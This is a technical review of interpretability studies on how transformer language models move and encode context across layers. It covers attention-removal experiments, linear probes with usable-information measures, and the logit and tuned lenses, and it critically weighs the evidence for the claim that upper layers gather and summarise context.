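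The two removal procedures should have the same effect in Llama-style models, as long as the rest of the layer runs normally. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped the normalisation before the attention step, while Yan left all normalisation in place, but in these models that normalisation feeds only the attention step.

The most likely remaining explanations for the difference are the models themselves and some effect of skipping attention that is unrelated to earlier tokens. Running Yan's experiment on Llemma-7B would help separate these. Until someone does, the Llemma result is weak evidence that arithmetic needs late transfer, and the Llama-3 result shows that it doesn't always.

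### Copying a name from the prompt

The best evidence for late gathering comes from a simpler task, in which the model is told that Einstein is my friend and has to answer "Einstein" when asked for my friend's name. The answer is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall anything about physics or physicists. He et al. studied this task in Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model from 2025, using 100 names and five prompt templates.

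Experimenters often study such transfers by injection. They take a state from a layer that has attended to the name, insert it into a prompt without the name, and see whether the model can produce the name. He et al. object that the layer of injection also determines how many layers remain to finish the computation. If an injection near the top fails, the state may have lacked the name, or the model may have had too few layers left to use it.

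Their alternative gives the last token access to the name only within a fixed window of layers. For a window from layer 16 to layer 26, say, it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt with "Einstein" up to layer 16 and store the state at the name.
2. Insert that state into a copy of the prompt that has an unrelated token in place of the name, and run layers 16 to 26. The last token can now read "Einstein".
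3. Take the last token's state from layer 26, insert it into a fresh run of the prompt without the name, and let the model finish.

The other words can't attend to the name in any of the runs, so they can't carry it out of the window. He and colleagues moved windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers through the model. Windows in the first half never produced the name. In the second half, success was high around layer 20, dropped around layer 24, and rose again near the top. The best 12-layer windows came close to full recovery.

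This shows only that some late layers can copy a name when the others can't. To test whether the model normally relies on those layers, He and colleagues blocked attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. Blocking it in the first half of the model caused few or no errors. Blocking it in the second half caused many, especially just past the middle and at the end, but few around layer 24.

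The last third of a 36-layer model starts at layer 25, so one of the two important groups lies below the upper layers and the other lies within them. The transfer claim is true for the second group, and the evidence is hard to dismiss because the model can copy the name with these layers but makes many errors without them.

However, they transfer a single word, and the rest of the sentence has a more indirect role. When He and colleagues stopped the other words from attending to the name, the last token could still attend to it, but the answers got worse. Almost half the time, the model referred to the right person by a different name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the templates, it often failed altogether. For example, it answered "Mouse" when asked which of "apple", "mouse", "Nobel" and "flute" was a person's name.

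The other words generally don't hold a copy of the name. When the last token could attend to them but not to the name, nearly all the answers were wrong. Descriptions were a partial exception. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" led to noticeably more correct answers, though most were still wrong. Adding "a human", or a profession that didn't fit, helped little.

In the two templates that failed, the other words seem to guide the last token's attention instead. When those words could no longer attend to the name, the last token gave it much less weight in late layers. When He and colleagues restored the original weights, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. Letting the other words attend to the name in just two early layers, 5 and 6, also repaired much of the damage.

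In the box task, CodeLlama-13B similarly separated locating an object from fetching its name. In both cases, the computation that depends on the whole sentence happens largely in lower layers and determines which word the later layers fetch. The later layers do transfer information, but this is only weak evidence that upper layers combine information from across the sentence.

It may also explain why names and capitals gave different boundaries. To name the capital of Italy, a model must look something up, and the layers above the transfer may have to turn the result into a city. A name that is already in the text doesn't need these steps, so the model can fetch it later. The experiments used different models and methods, so this is only a guess.

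### Taking the prompt out of the upper layers

Removing the upper layers' attention to the prompt would also make models more efficient to run. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of every earlier token at every layer to avoid recomputing them. For a long prompt, this KV cache takes up a lot of memory, and the model reads it again for each new token.

Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, propose SPEED, a method that processes the prompt only up to layer K. Generated tokens still go through every layer, but above layer K they can attend only to other generated tokens and, in the main version, to the marker at the start of the prompt. They trained several versions of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, using the same data each time, and averaged each version's scores on 11 benchmarks.

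| Last layer with access to the prompt | Average with start marker | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (ordinary model) | 51.4 | – |
| 28 | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| 24 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| 16 | 45.4 | 44.3 |

Removing the prompt from the top eight layers lowered the score by 0.2 points, which is too little to mean much because the comparison rests on single training runs. It also reduced the cache by a quarter with a 128,000-token prompt. Extending the removal down to layer 20, slightly more than the last third of the layers, lowered the score by 1.5 points. Scores for code hardly changed, but mathematics fell from 46.6 to 42.9 and instruction following from 36.1 to 32.3.

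The start marker accounted for about two points at layer 24, although it contains no information about the prompt. This fits its role as an attention sink and suggests that part of the damage in noise experiments comes from destroying the sink rather than losing information.

In a further version, Oh and colleagues also stopped generated tokens from attending to one another above layer 24, so each could attend only to itself and the start marker. The average fell from 51.2 to 47.2, with losses in every category. So the top eight layers do gather useful information from the text the model has just written. Some of that information may originate in the prompt, since each generated token attends to the prompt in the lower layers and could pass information on. The result supports the suspicion that noise harmed summaries partly by damaging the words already generated. The added restriction doesn't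 affect the first token after a prompt, because there are no earlier generated tokens to attend to.

All these versions were trained under the restriction, though. Their scores show that a model can do all its reading of the prompt below layer 24 if training requires it, but not that an ordinary model does so. The relevant comparison is with a model that had normal access to the prompt in training and lost it in the upper layers only at test time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, such a model answered 55.4% correctly with full access, 55.3% with access up to layer 28, and 37.5% with access up to layer 24. The corresponding figures on TriviaQA were 78.3%, 77.5% and 66.9%. The version trained for a cutoff at layer 24 scored 55.4% on HotpotQA and 78.9% on TriviaQA.

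This is better evidence about ordinary models than the main results, and it supports the opposite conclusion. An unadapted Llama-3.1-8B seems to depend on attending to the prompt somewhere in layers 25 to 28, which are all upper layers. The test-time version apparently also lacked the start marker, which may explain some of the drop in performance. But it lacked the marker with a cutoff at layer 28 too, and performance barely dropped. So for questions about long documents, some transfer probably does happen in the last third of the layers, even though training can move it lower.

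Other designs let the upper layers keep access to the prompt but compute the keys and values for those layers from lower-layer states. Oh and colleagues describe SwiftKV as a method of this kind and compare its speed with that of their own method. Sharing keys and values across layers is in effect a trained form of freezing, whereas SPEED is a trained form of removal. If a model with shared keys and values works well, its upper layers don't need a deeply processed version of the prompt, but they may still be reading from it all the time. The model's success is therefore not evidence against the transfer claim. It also can't show where a standard model gathers information, because the weights have adapted to the design.

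### Attention weight and causal effect

Attention weights are much easier to record than the effects of an intervention, but a layer that gives earlier tokens a lot of weight does not necessarily gather information from them. In the ordinary instruction-tuned model that Oh and colleagues trained, generated tokens attended most to the user's prompt in layer 1 for questions of knowledge and reasoning. But they spread that attention widely, and it became most selective only in layers 13 and 14. Oh and colleagues treat these measurements as a diagnostic, not as causal evidence.

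A large attention weight can have little effect because a head adds each value vector multiplied by its weight. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The head may also copy information that the state already contains or that later layers don't use.

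*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) reports a mismatch between attention weight and effect, though in an artificial setting. The researchers optimised a single input vector until a model with fixed weights could reproduce a whole passage from it, on average more than 1,400 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector received 20% to 60% of all attention in some layers. It also interfered with other tasks. Placing it before questions from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations, lowered accuracy from 62% to 41%, even though the original text was still present.

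To see which layers were responsible, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector one layer at a time. The layers that attended to it most were late in the network, but blocking any one of them barely changed the HellaSwag score or the reproduction of the passage. Blocking single early layers made the reproduction much less accurate.

They then blocked layers cumulatively. Blocking from the bottom up returned HellaSwag accuracy to normal after the first several layers. When they blocked from the top down, accuracy stayed low until the block reached the early layers. Two smaller models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, showed the same pattern. The early layers had presumably already spread the vector's influence to other tokens, so blocking the direct route only in later layers did not restore accuracy.

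The experiment can't show that heavy late attention usually makes no difference, because an optimised vector in first position is very different from an ordinary word, and the first position tends to attract attention anyway. Late attention clearly mattered in the name-copying task, since restoring the original attention weights in the two failing templates corrected nearly all the answers. The weights alone would have looked much the same in both studies, so it was necessary to change them to find out whether the model depended on them.

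## Probing: what a classifier can read from each layer

Removing attention can show that a prediction depends on earlier tokens, but it can't reveal information that makes no difference to the prediction. For example, a layer may encode that two clauses of a sentence are in an odd order without this affecting which word the model predicts next. Probes can detect such information because the experimenter chooses what they are trained to classify.

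### Training one probe per layer

To look for sentiment in a 32-layer model, an experimenter runs a few thousand labelled reviews through the model and stores one hidden state per review after each layer. Each layer gets its own probe, which learns from most of the reviews and then has to label the rest. The model's own weights stay fixed. Most probes are linear, which means that they compute

p(label | h) = softmax(W h + b)

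where h is the hidden state, and W and b are the only numbers the probe learns. Plotting the 32 test scores against depth gives a layer profile.

What a probe can read from each layer depends heavily on which token supplies the hidden state. In "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?", the state at "What" can't reflect the name that follows, but the state at the question mark can reflect the whole question. Only a probe at the position where the model makes its prediction tests whether information has reached that position. Many studies instead average the states at all tokens (mean pooling). In "The Space Needle is in downtown", a probe on the average could find the landmark's city because the state at "Needle" contains it, even if the state at "downtown" doesn't.

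Averaged and last-token vectors can also differ in how well they reflect a sentence's meaning rather than its wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sentence's vector is closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, averaged vectors passed this test more often than last-token vectors on factual sentences. The difference was usually smaller on scene descriptions.

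The type of classifier matters because a linear probe can detect two features separately but miss their combination. Suppose a state records whether the subject is plural and whether the verb is plural, and the label is whether they agree. A linear probe can extract either feature perfectly and still do no better than chance on agreement, since no straight boundary separates the matching pairs from the mismatched ones. A small neural network could solve the task, but the probe, rather than the model, might then be combining the features. When a linear probe starts to succeed at some layer, the information may have just arrived, or the model may have converted existing information into a form the probe can read.

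Flexible probes can also memorise. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels, a control task that Ju and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019). The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control. If a probe has 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control, the result mostly reflects the probe's own capacity to learn. Scores of 90% and 55% would reveal more about the model. Researchers can also run the probe on randomised states. Neither check rules out the possibility that the probe succeeds through superficial cues, which *Internal Planning in Language Models* lists among the main criticisms of probing.

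### Usable information in bits

Accuracy is a coarse measure, because it counts a hesitant correct prediction the same as a confident one. Ju and colleagues therefore measured usable information, which Ethayarajh and others had proposed for judging how difficult a dataset is. For a fixed family of probes V, hidden states R and labels Y, it is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any probe in the family can reach without the hidden state as input, and H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average with it. The difference is how many bits of information about the label probes in this family can extract from the hidden state.

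With two equally common labels, a probe with no input does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose a probe on layer 10 always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, and a probe on layer 25 always gives it 0.9. Both have an accuracy of 100%. The remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits at layer 10 and −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits at layer 25, so the usable information is 0.26 bits at layer 10 and 0.85 bits at layer 25.

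The information a linear probe can extract from a hidden state is never negative, because the probe can ignore the state by setting its weights to zero. Estimates from test data can still be negative. If two labels are equally common and a probe is 90% confident every time but wrong half the time, its average loss is 1.74 bits, and the estimate is 1 − 1.74 = −0.74 bits. A negative estimate means the probe learned something from the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones.

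The definition refers to a family of probes because the amount of usable information depends on which probes are used to extract it. In the agreement example, the state holds no usable information for linear probes but one bit for small neural networks. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, even though a layer can't add information about the passage that wasn't already in the states below it.

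### Passages that change the answer

The main probing support for the idea that upper layers hold more context comes from a study by Ju and colleagues, which used this measure. They had ChatGPT write 200 passages about each of 50 well-known facts, with 100 supporting the true answer and 100 supporting a false one. For the question about Mike Flanagan's occupation, half the passages described him as a film director and half as a graphic designer. The model read one passage, followed by the question and an instruction to answer only from the passage. A linear probe then tried to predict, from the model's state at one token of the question, whether the passage supported the true answer or the false one.

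The question is worded the same way in all 200 prompts, so the state at "occupation" can differ between prompts only through what attention brought in from the passage. As intended, the chat versions of LLaMA 2 rarely gave the true answer after a false passage. The 7B model did so in 5% of cases, the 13B model in 6% and the 70B model in 15%.

At the question's last token, usable information rose with depth in all three models. In the 7B and 13B models, which have 32 and 40 layers, it reached high values fairly early. In the 80-layer 70B model, it rose slowly and fell again in the last few layers. Ju and colleagues suggest that a model with so many layers can encode the context without the last few.

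Ju and colleagues also compared how much usable information different tokens held. In the lower layers, the words that name the subject and the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", held more than the rest. The difference shrank with depth, and in the upper layers the other tokens held more. This result led Ju and colleagues to propose that attention spreads context knowledge across tokens.

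Even at face value, these results are stronger evidence that the information is present than that it is transferred. Probe performance at the last token rose most steeply in the early layers, so a linear probe could read much of the information well before the last third of the model. The upper layers do encode more, but most of the increase occurs in lower layers.

### Stored context or the coming answer

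The label in this experiment also determines the answer. If the passage contains "film director", the model will output that too, so a probe that separates the two kinds of passage might be detecting the word the model is about to produce.

At the top layer this isn't just a possibility. Suppose that the answers start with "film" and "graphic". At the prediction position, the model prefers "film" whenever

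(w_film − w_graphic) · x > 0

where x is the normalised final state and the two w's are rows of the decoding matrix. This is itself a linear probe. LLaMA's normalisation divides the state by a positive number and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, so a linear probe on the unnormalised state can draw the same boundary. If the model follows the passages and the answers start differently, the architecture guarantees that the top layer separates the two kinds of passage. The right-hand end of the curve is fixed in advance, much as it was in the restoration experiments. Ju and colleagues themselves give a related explanation for the smaller models, whose last layers they say encode crucial information because the model has to produce the right answer.

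The pattern across tokens partly fits this explanation. The tokens that gained information late included "Answer" and the colon after it, which come just before the reply. But in the Flanagan example, probes on the 13B model also succeeded in upper layers at "What", which is followed by "is" in every prompt, so the coming answer can't explain that result.

A different confound, the subject matter of the passages, might explain the probe's success. Passages about a film director contain words like "screenwriter" and "filmography", while the others are about design. If the state at "What" only reflects this difference, the probe will succeed even if the model has stored nothing about Flanagan's occupation. In another of Ju and colleagues' examples, the probe could tell true passages from false ones at "Are", the first word of "Are Labradors dogs?", before the model had read what the question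 was about.

An experimenter could separate stored context from the coming answer by offering the two occupations as options A and B in random order. The model would then answer with a letter that doesn't identify the occupation by itself, and the experimenter could probe for either the letter or the occupation. Another option is to give the model a passage with two unrelated facts, ask about one, and probe for the other.

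### The password experiment

Ju and colleagues' second experiment used a fact that no model could have learned in training, the password to the president's laptop. They generated four random ten-character passwords and had ChatGPT write 100 passages for each. Because the four passwords were equally common, a classifier could read at most 2 bits about the password from any layer. All three chat models gave the right password 98% of the time.

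This rules out memory as an explanation, and it reduces the problem of subject matter, since every passage is about the same laptop. The main confound remains, because the label is still the answer.

In some runs, Ju and colleagues inserted up to five irrelevant passages between the relevant one and the question. The table shows the usable information, in bits, at the question's last token in the 70B model, averaged over groups of five layers, with layers numbered from 0.

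| Layers | No irrelevant passages | Five irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.04 | −0.45 |
| 35–39 | 1.08 | −0.44 |
| 40–44 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| 50–54 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 55–59 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| 65–69 | 1.64 | 1.08 |
| 75–79 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

The last third of this model starts at about layer 53. Without irrelevant passages, usable information peaks around that point and then falls by half. The upper layers of this model, the largest in the study most often cited for the upper-layer claim, therefore mostly lose usable information about the context. With five irrelevant passages, the password becomes available quite suddenly at layers 40 to 44, just above the middle. This is consistent with information being transferred below the upper layers, though a change in its format could produce the same jump.

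The drop in probe accuracy in the top layers is odd if the probe was detecting the coming answer, because a model about to write one of four passwords must have a final state that separates them. One possible reason is that chat models often begin a reply with words such as "The password is". The model then only has to predict "The" at the last prompt token, and can retrieve the password from the passage later. Another possibility is that the probe missed information that was present in the upper layers. It was trained on 320 passages, each represented by 8,192 dimensions, with the same learning rate at every layer, even though the magnitude of hidden states usually grows with depth.

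Ju and colleagues also checked whether position alone could produce the results. In the 7B model, they kept the password fixed and added zero to three line breaks before the question. A probe could barely predict the number of line breaks from the question's tokens, so small shifts in position probably don't explain the profile.

### Word order in Greek

Information that doesn't determine an answer often shows a different pattern of probe accuracy across layers. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, probed for word order in Greek relative clauses. In Greek, "the man that the woman saw" can also have the order "the man that saw the woman" with the same meaning, because case endings mark who saw whom. Both versions contain the same words, so a probe can't identify the order from vocabulary or subject matter.

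The main model was Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek version of Llama 3.1 with 32 layers, numbered from 0. The main experiment used 128 sentences. Each probe's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sentence of one type above a random sentence of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the clause began, the score stayed at chance in every layer, as expected. After the clause began, it was above chance from the early layers on, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance at the top. A larger set of 1,024 sentences and two related models gave the same general pattern.

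Zacharopoulos and colleagues tested whether word order disappears in the late layers or changes format by training a probe on one layer and testing it on another. Probes from layers 5 to 19 mostly worked on one another's layers, which suggests a shared format. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on a run of earlier layers, where it labelled 99.3% of the unusual verb-first clauses as having the standard order. The probe's weights also changed sign around layer 22, near the start of the last third. They conclude that the late layers recode word order toward the standard form.

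The 99.3% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the same probe also labelled 98.0% of the standard clauses as standard. It gave nearly every sentence the same label and was right 49.3% of the time. A difference in scale could cause this. If a feature ranges from 10 to 20 in late layers and from 1 to 2 in early ones, a cutoff of 15 puts every early state on the same side. Zacharopoulos and colleagues did normalise the features, but such a uniform bias suggests that some offset remained. The AUC below 0.5 is better evidence for a reversal, because it depends on how the probe ranks the sentences and not on the cutoff.

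The probe was also unusually limited because it received only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the hidden states after the clause boundary. Word order could remain in the upper-layer states in a form that these statistics don't capture. And because the statistics pool several tokens, the profile doesn't show what information reached the last token.

### Sentence structure at the last token

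In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) applied linear probes to the last token in three OPT models and three Pythia models, which ranged from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The tasks came from the SentEval collection, and each probe had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences.

Three of the tasks need information from several words: detecting whether two neighbouring words have swapped places, whether a random noun has replaced the original, and whether two coordinate clauses are in reverse order. Accuracy on these tasks peaked near the layer where the model's states had their highest intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the states vary. That layer was 13 of 32 in Pythia-6.9b, 12 of 24 in Pythia-410m, 15 of 24 in OPT-1.3b and 25 of 40 in OPT-13b, all before the last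 third of the layers. In the smallest OPT model it was layer 9 of 12, where the last third begins. Accuracy declined with depth on two surface tasks, naming a word that occurs in the sentence and judging the sentence's length.

By contrast, when Cheng and colleagues trained a linear map from each layer to the model's vocabulary, the last layer predicted the next token best in all six models.

This is good evidence for presence. Whether two clauses are in reverse order depends on the whole sentence, and in most of these models a probe could extract it from the last token most easily around the middle layers. The result also counts against the quality claim for these properties, because the upper layers made them harder to extract. However, OPT and Pythia date from 2022 and 2023, and the curves don't show which layers brought the information to the last token.

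### Word identity and word meaning

Sentence structure is harder to recover from the top layers than from the middle ones. Rizwan and colleagues found a less regular pattern for the identity of the current token. They trained a linear probe for each layer to identify the token at a position from its hidden state. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest in the middle of the model, partly recovered in later layers, and dropped again near the end.

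A prediction of the next word can reveal the current one, which may explain some of the recovery. For example, a state that strongly predicts "Angeles" is probably at "Los". This doesn't explain the final drop, since predictions are sharpest in the last layers.

Studies differ on the depth at which information about a word's meaning peaks. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) cites another group's experiment on the 32-layer Llama 2, in which information about which sense of a word applies was strongest around layers 6 to 8. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the hidden states of words such as "bear" in two contexts. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the typical cosine distance between the two states was 0.38 in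 early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late ones. The distance also rose and then fell in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B, while the next-token predictions for the two contexts kept diverging up to the top layer.

A smaller cosine distance between two states doesn't necessarily mean that a probe can read less from them, though. For example, the states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 3 to the third coordinate of both reduces the distance to 0.1 but doesn't change the difference between the vectors, so a linear probe can separate them just as easily. Late layers might add a large shared component of this kind without losing the word's meaning.

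Some of the sentence pairs also cause a problem in an autoregressive model. One pair compares "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" with "bank" in a sentence about depositing money. In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so the causal mask blocks information about "river" from reaching the state at "bank" in every layer. The distance between the two "bank" states therefore reflects different preceding words rather than two known meanings. Other pairs, such as "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud", avoid the problem because the distinguishing word comes first.

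### Does only useful information survive?

The curves may rise for context knowledge and fall for syntax because properties that help predict the next token persist into the upper layers, while others fade. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) already described language models as losing information about the past from layer to layer while forming predictions about the future. The training objective gives a reason to expect this, since it rewards the top layer only for predicting the next token.

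Several results are consistent with the upper layers mainly keeping information that helps predict the next word. The order of clauses in a completed sentence rarely affects the next word, and SentEval accuracy falls while predictions improve. In the Greek sentences, the same final verb follows the clause whatever its word order. Ju and colleagues' smaller models keep the information that determines their answer.

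*How Much is Left?* (2026) studied another forward-looking property, the number of tokens a model has left to write. It trained probes to estimate this number from Qwen3-4B as the model solved school maths problems. The average error fell through the middle third of the layers and stayed at about 80 tokens in the upper third. The information persisted in the upper layers, as the proposal would predict, although the number of tokens left is usually only loosely related to the next token.

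Other results fit less well. The partial recovery of word identity is unexpected, since the current word would seem to matter less as the prediction forms. In the 2019 study, word identity returned in the top layers of masked language models, which have to output the word at that position, but not in ordinary language models. The password also became harder to decode in the 70B model, even though it determined the answer, except when the reply began with other words.

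The strongest counterexample comes from vision-language models. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three of these models a picture of coloured shapes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then probed the final layer's scores for the first word of the answer. This comes close to the test that Ju and colleagues' design lacks, because the probe tests for something other than the yes-or-no answer, such as the sphere's size.

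In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe that used only the two highest-ranked scores, essentially those for "Yes" and "No", identified the object's size with 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With 30 to 40 scores, accuracy was 73%, and with several hundred it was 87%. A probe on the best hidden layer reached 89%. These averages include questions that mentioned the size, but probes also recovered properties that the question left out, with somewhat lower accuracy. They could also partly recover the number of other objects in the picture. The scores are a linear function of the normalised final state, so that state must contain at least as much information as the scores do.

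This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unneeded information disappears, but it makes more sense given how little the training loss depends on unlikely words. If a token has a probability of 0.0001, raising its score by 1 increases that to about 0.00027 and barely affects any other token. The scores of hundreds of irrelevant words can therefore carry information about the sphere's size with almost no effect on the loss. The proposal would then be true of whatever dominates the upper-layer state, but not of the rest of what a probe can find there. Text-only models may behave differently, and the experiment doesn't directly compare the final hidden state with the middle ones.

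Profiles also vary between models for reasons unrelated to the next token. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports probes that used averaged states to distinguish sentiment, arithmetic and question-answering prompts. Accuracy levelled off in the final layers of GPT-2 medium but peaked in the middle layers of DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites earlier work which found that some reported layer effects may be artefacts of token position and training dynamics.

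### Decodable and used

A probe learns whichever direction in the hidden state best predicts the label, but the layers above may not use that direction. In the picture experiment, a probe can recover the sphere's size from the final state, although the model only has to answer "Yes" or "No" and the size may play no part in that answer. As Fedzechkina and colleagues put it, probing shows that the information is available, not that the model uses it causally. *When Models Know More Than They Say* found a related gap in behaviour for complex analogies, where prompting a model didn't always bring out what a probe could extract from its states.

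To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, an experimenter has to change the state. One method is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the prediction gets worse, as Tigges and colleagues did with sentiment at commas. Deleting a random direction of the same size is a sensible control, because any damage to a state may lower accuracy somewhat.

Scott and colleagues exchanged the states of an ambiguous word between two contexts and checked the ten most likely next tokens. After exchanges in late layers, about 95% of these tokens matched the context that the state came from, compared with 23% to 34% in early layers for most models and directions. The researchers take this as causal evidence that late states still carry the difference in meaning. But the exchange transfers the whole state, including the nearly finished prediction, so any transformer would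 show a close match in the top layers. The result doesn't show whether late states still contain a distinct representation of the word's meaning.

A low probe score doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. With five irrelevant passages, probes could not recover the password from the last token in layers 20 to 39 of the 70B model, but the model still answered correctly almost every time. The password was presumably still available at the tokens of the passage that stated it, where attention in later layers could reach it.

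## Do upper-layer states summarise the sentence or predict the next token?

A probe tests for one property at a time, so it can show that an upper-layer state holds a sentence's sentiment, but not whether the state consists mostly of such information or mostly of a prediction of the next word. The quality claim depends on that balance. To examine the state as a whole, researchers either decode it into a ranking of possible next words or measure how close it is to the states of other sentences.

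### Reading intermediate states as predictions

The logit lens decodes an intermediate hidden state as if it came from the last layer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). For the state h(l) at some position after layer l,

logit lens(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W is its decoding matrix. The true final state equals h(l) plus everything that the later layers add. The lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

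The post applies the lens to GPT-2 XL as it processes the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", the top guess was first "million" and then a comma, although the right word was "billion". Guesses in the very early layers often made no sense. By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually among the top candidates, and later layers mostly reordered those candidates.

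Some predictions settled in much later layers. One test text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma", gave one meaning of the word, and then repeated the phrase to introduce another. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top-ranked prediction only in the very last layers. This resembles the late copying of names in Qwen3-8B. However, the information may have arrived earlier, in a format that the output layer can't decode.

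### Correcting for changes of format

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the decoding rows are (1, 0) for "Seattle" and (−1, 0) for "Portland". A middle layer stores the city in the second number, as (0, 2) for Seattle and (0, −2) for Portland. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives both words a score of 0 in either case, so its scores don't distinguish the cities. A linear map that swaps the two numbers turns (0, 2) into (2, 0). The scores are then 2 for "Seattle" and −2 for "Portland", which gives "Seattle" a probability of 98%.

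Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, learned a map of this kind for every layer:

tuned lens(l) = softmax(W · norm(A_l h(l) + b_l))

The matrix A_l converts the layer's format into the format the output layer uses, and the vector b_l approximates what the missing layers add on average. Both are trained to reproduce the model's own final probabilities, not the word that actually came next. This training does little to make the lens learn facts about language that the model doesn't use.

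The correction makes a large difference in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample passage, while the logit lens did not. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the current token first in more than half of the layers. The logit lens also favoured certain words regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word frequencies differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the outputs of a very small and a much larger Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens reduced this bias considerably.

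An answer that appears late in the logit lens may therefore have been present much earlier, in a format the lens couldn't read. The tuned lens shows more accurately when an answer arrives, although it still misses information that a linear map can't convert. Neither lens can show how well a state summarises the sentence, because both decode only the next token. If a state at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL decodes as "Seattle", it may hold a great deal more about the sentence or nothing else.

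### Predicting beyond the next token

A state that summarised the sentence should also help to predict words after the next one. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Future Lens* on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and they tried to recover "York" from a single state at "in".

One method trained a linear map from that state to the final state the model would later have at "New". Other methods transplanted the state into the end of an unrelated prompt, either a generic phrase or ten vectors optimised for the purpose, and let the model continue from there. The table shows how often each method matched GPT-J's prediction at the best layer, on 1,000 positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

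| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, generic prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, optimised prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A baseline using only word-pair counts got 20.1% of the second tokens right. A single state thus contains some information about later words, though much less than about the next one. The advantage was not limited to names like "New York", since the optimised prompt did about equally well or slightly worse on named entities.

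The transplant figures overstate how much the state holds, because the model also received the correct words in between. It was given "New" before predicting "York", and three such words before predicting the fourth. This probably explains why accuracy with the generic prompt rises with distance. The linear map receives only the state, and its accuracy falls to 16%.

With the optimised prompt, predictions of later tokens were best from layer 14, while predictions of the next token were best from the last layer. Part of the decline in later-token predictions after layer 14 is unavoidable. The transplanted state can affect later positions only through attention in the layers above it, so a transplant after layer 28 can't affect them at all. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that the upper layers discard information about later words.

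Pal and colleagues also decoded continuations from each layer's state at "from" in the prompt "Marty McFly from". The earliest layers gave places such as Australia or Boston. The film began to appear around layer 6, so the lower layers had already connected the name with it. By layer 25 the decoded continuation was "Back to the Future", with high confidence. The state at layer 25 may hold less than the full title, though, because the rest is easy to guess once the model has produced "Back".

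A later experiment avoids the transplant problem. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took prefixes of 50 to 150 tokens and scored methods by how highly they ranked each of the following tokens. The top-layer state at the prefix's last token did best on the next token, but its score dropped sharply on the two after that, where an aggregate of attention values from the whole prefix scored 10 to 15 points higher. The comparison somewhat favours the values, because the probe weighted them using queries from the later positions, which the top-layer state couldn't draw on. Still, the sharp drop suggests that this state is mostly about the next token.

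### Comparing layers as sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a vector that should lie close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Benchmarks test this in several ways, for example by comparing the similarity of two vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences are, or by checking whether the vectors of texts on the same topic form clusters. An embedding can score well on these benchmarks without containing any prediction of the next token.

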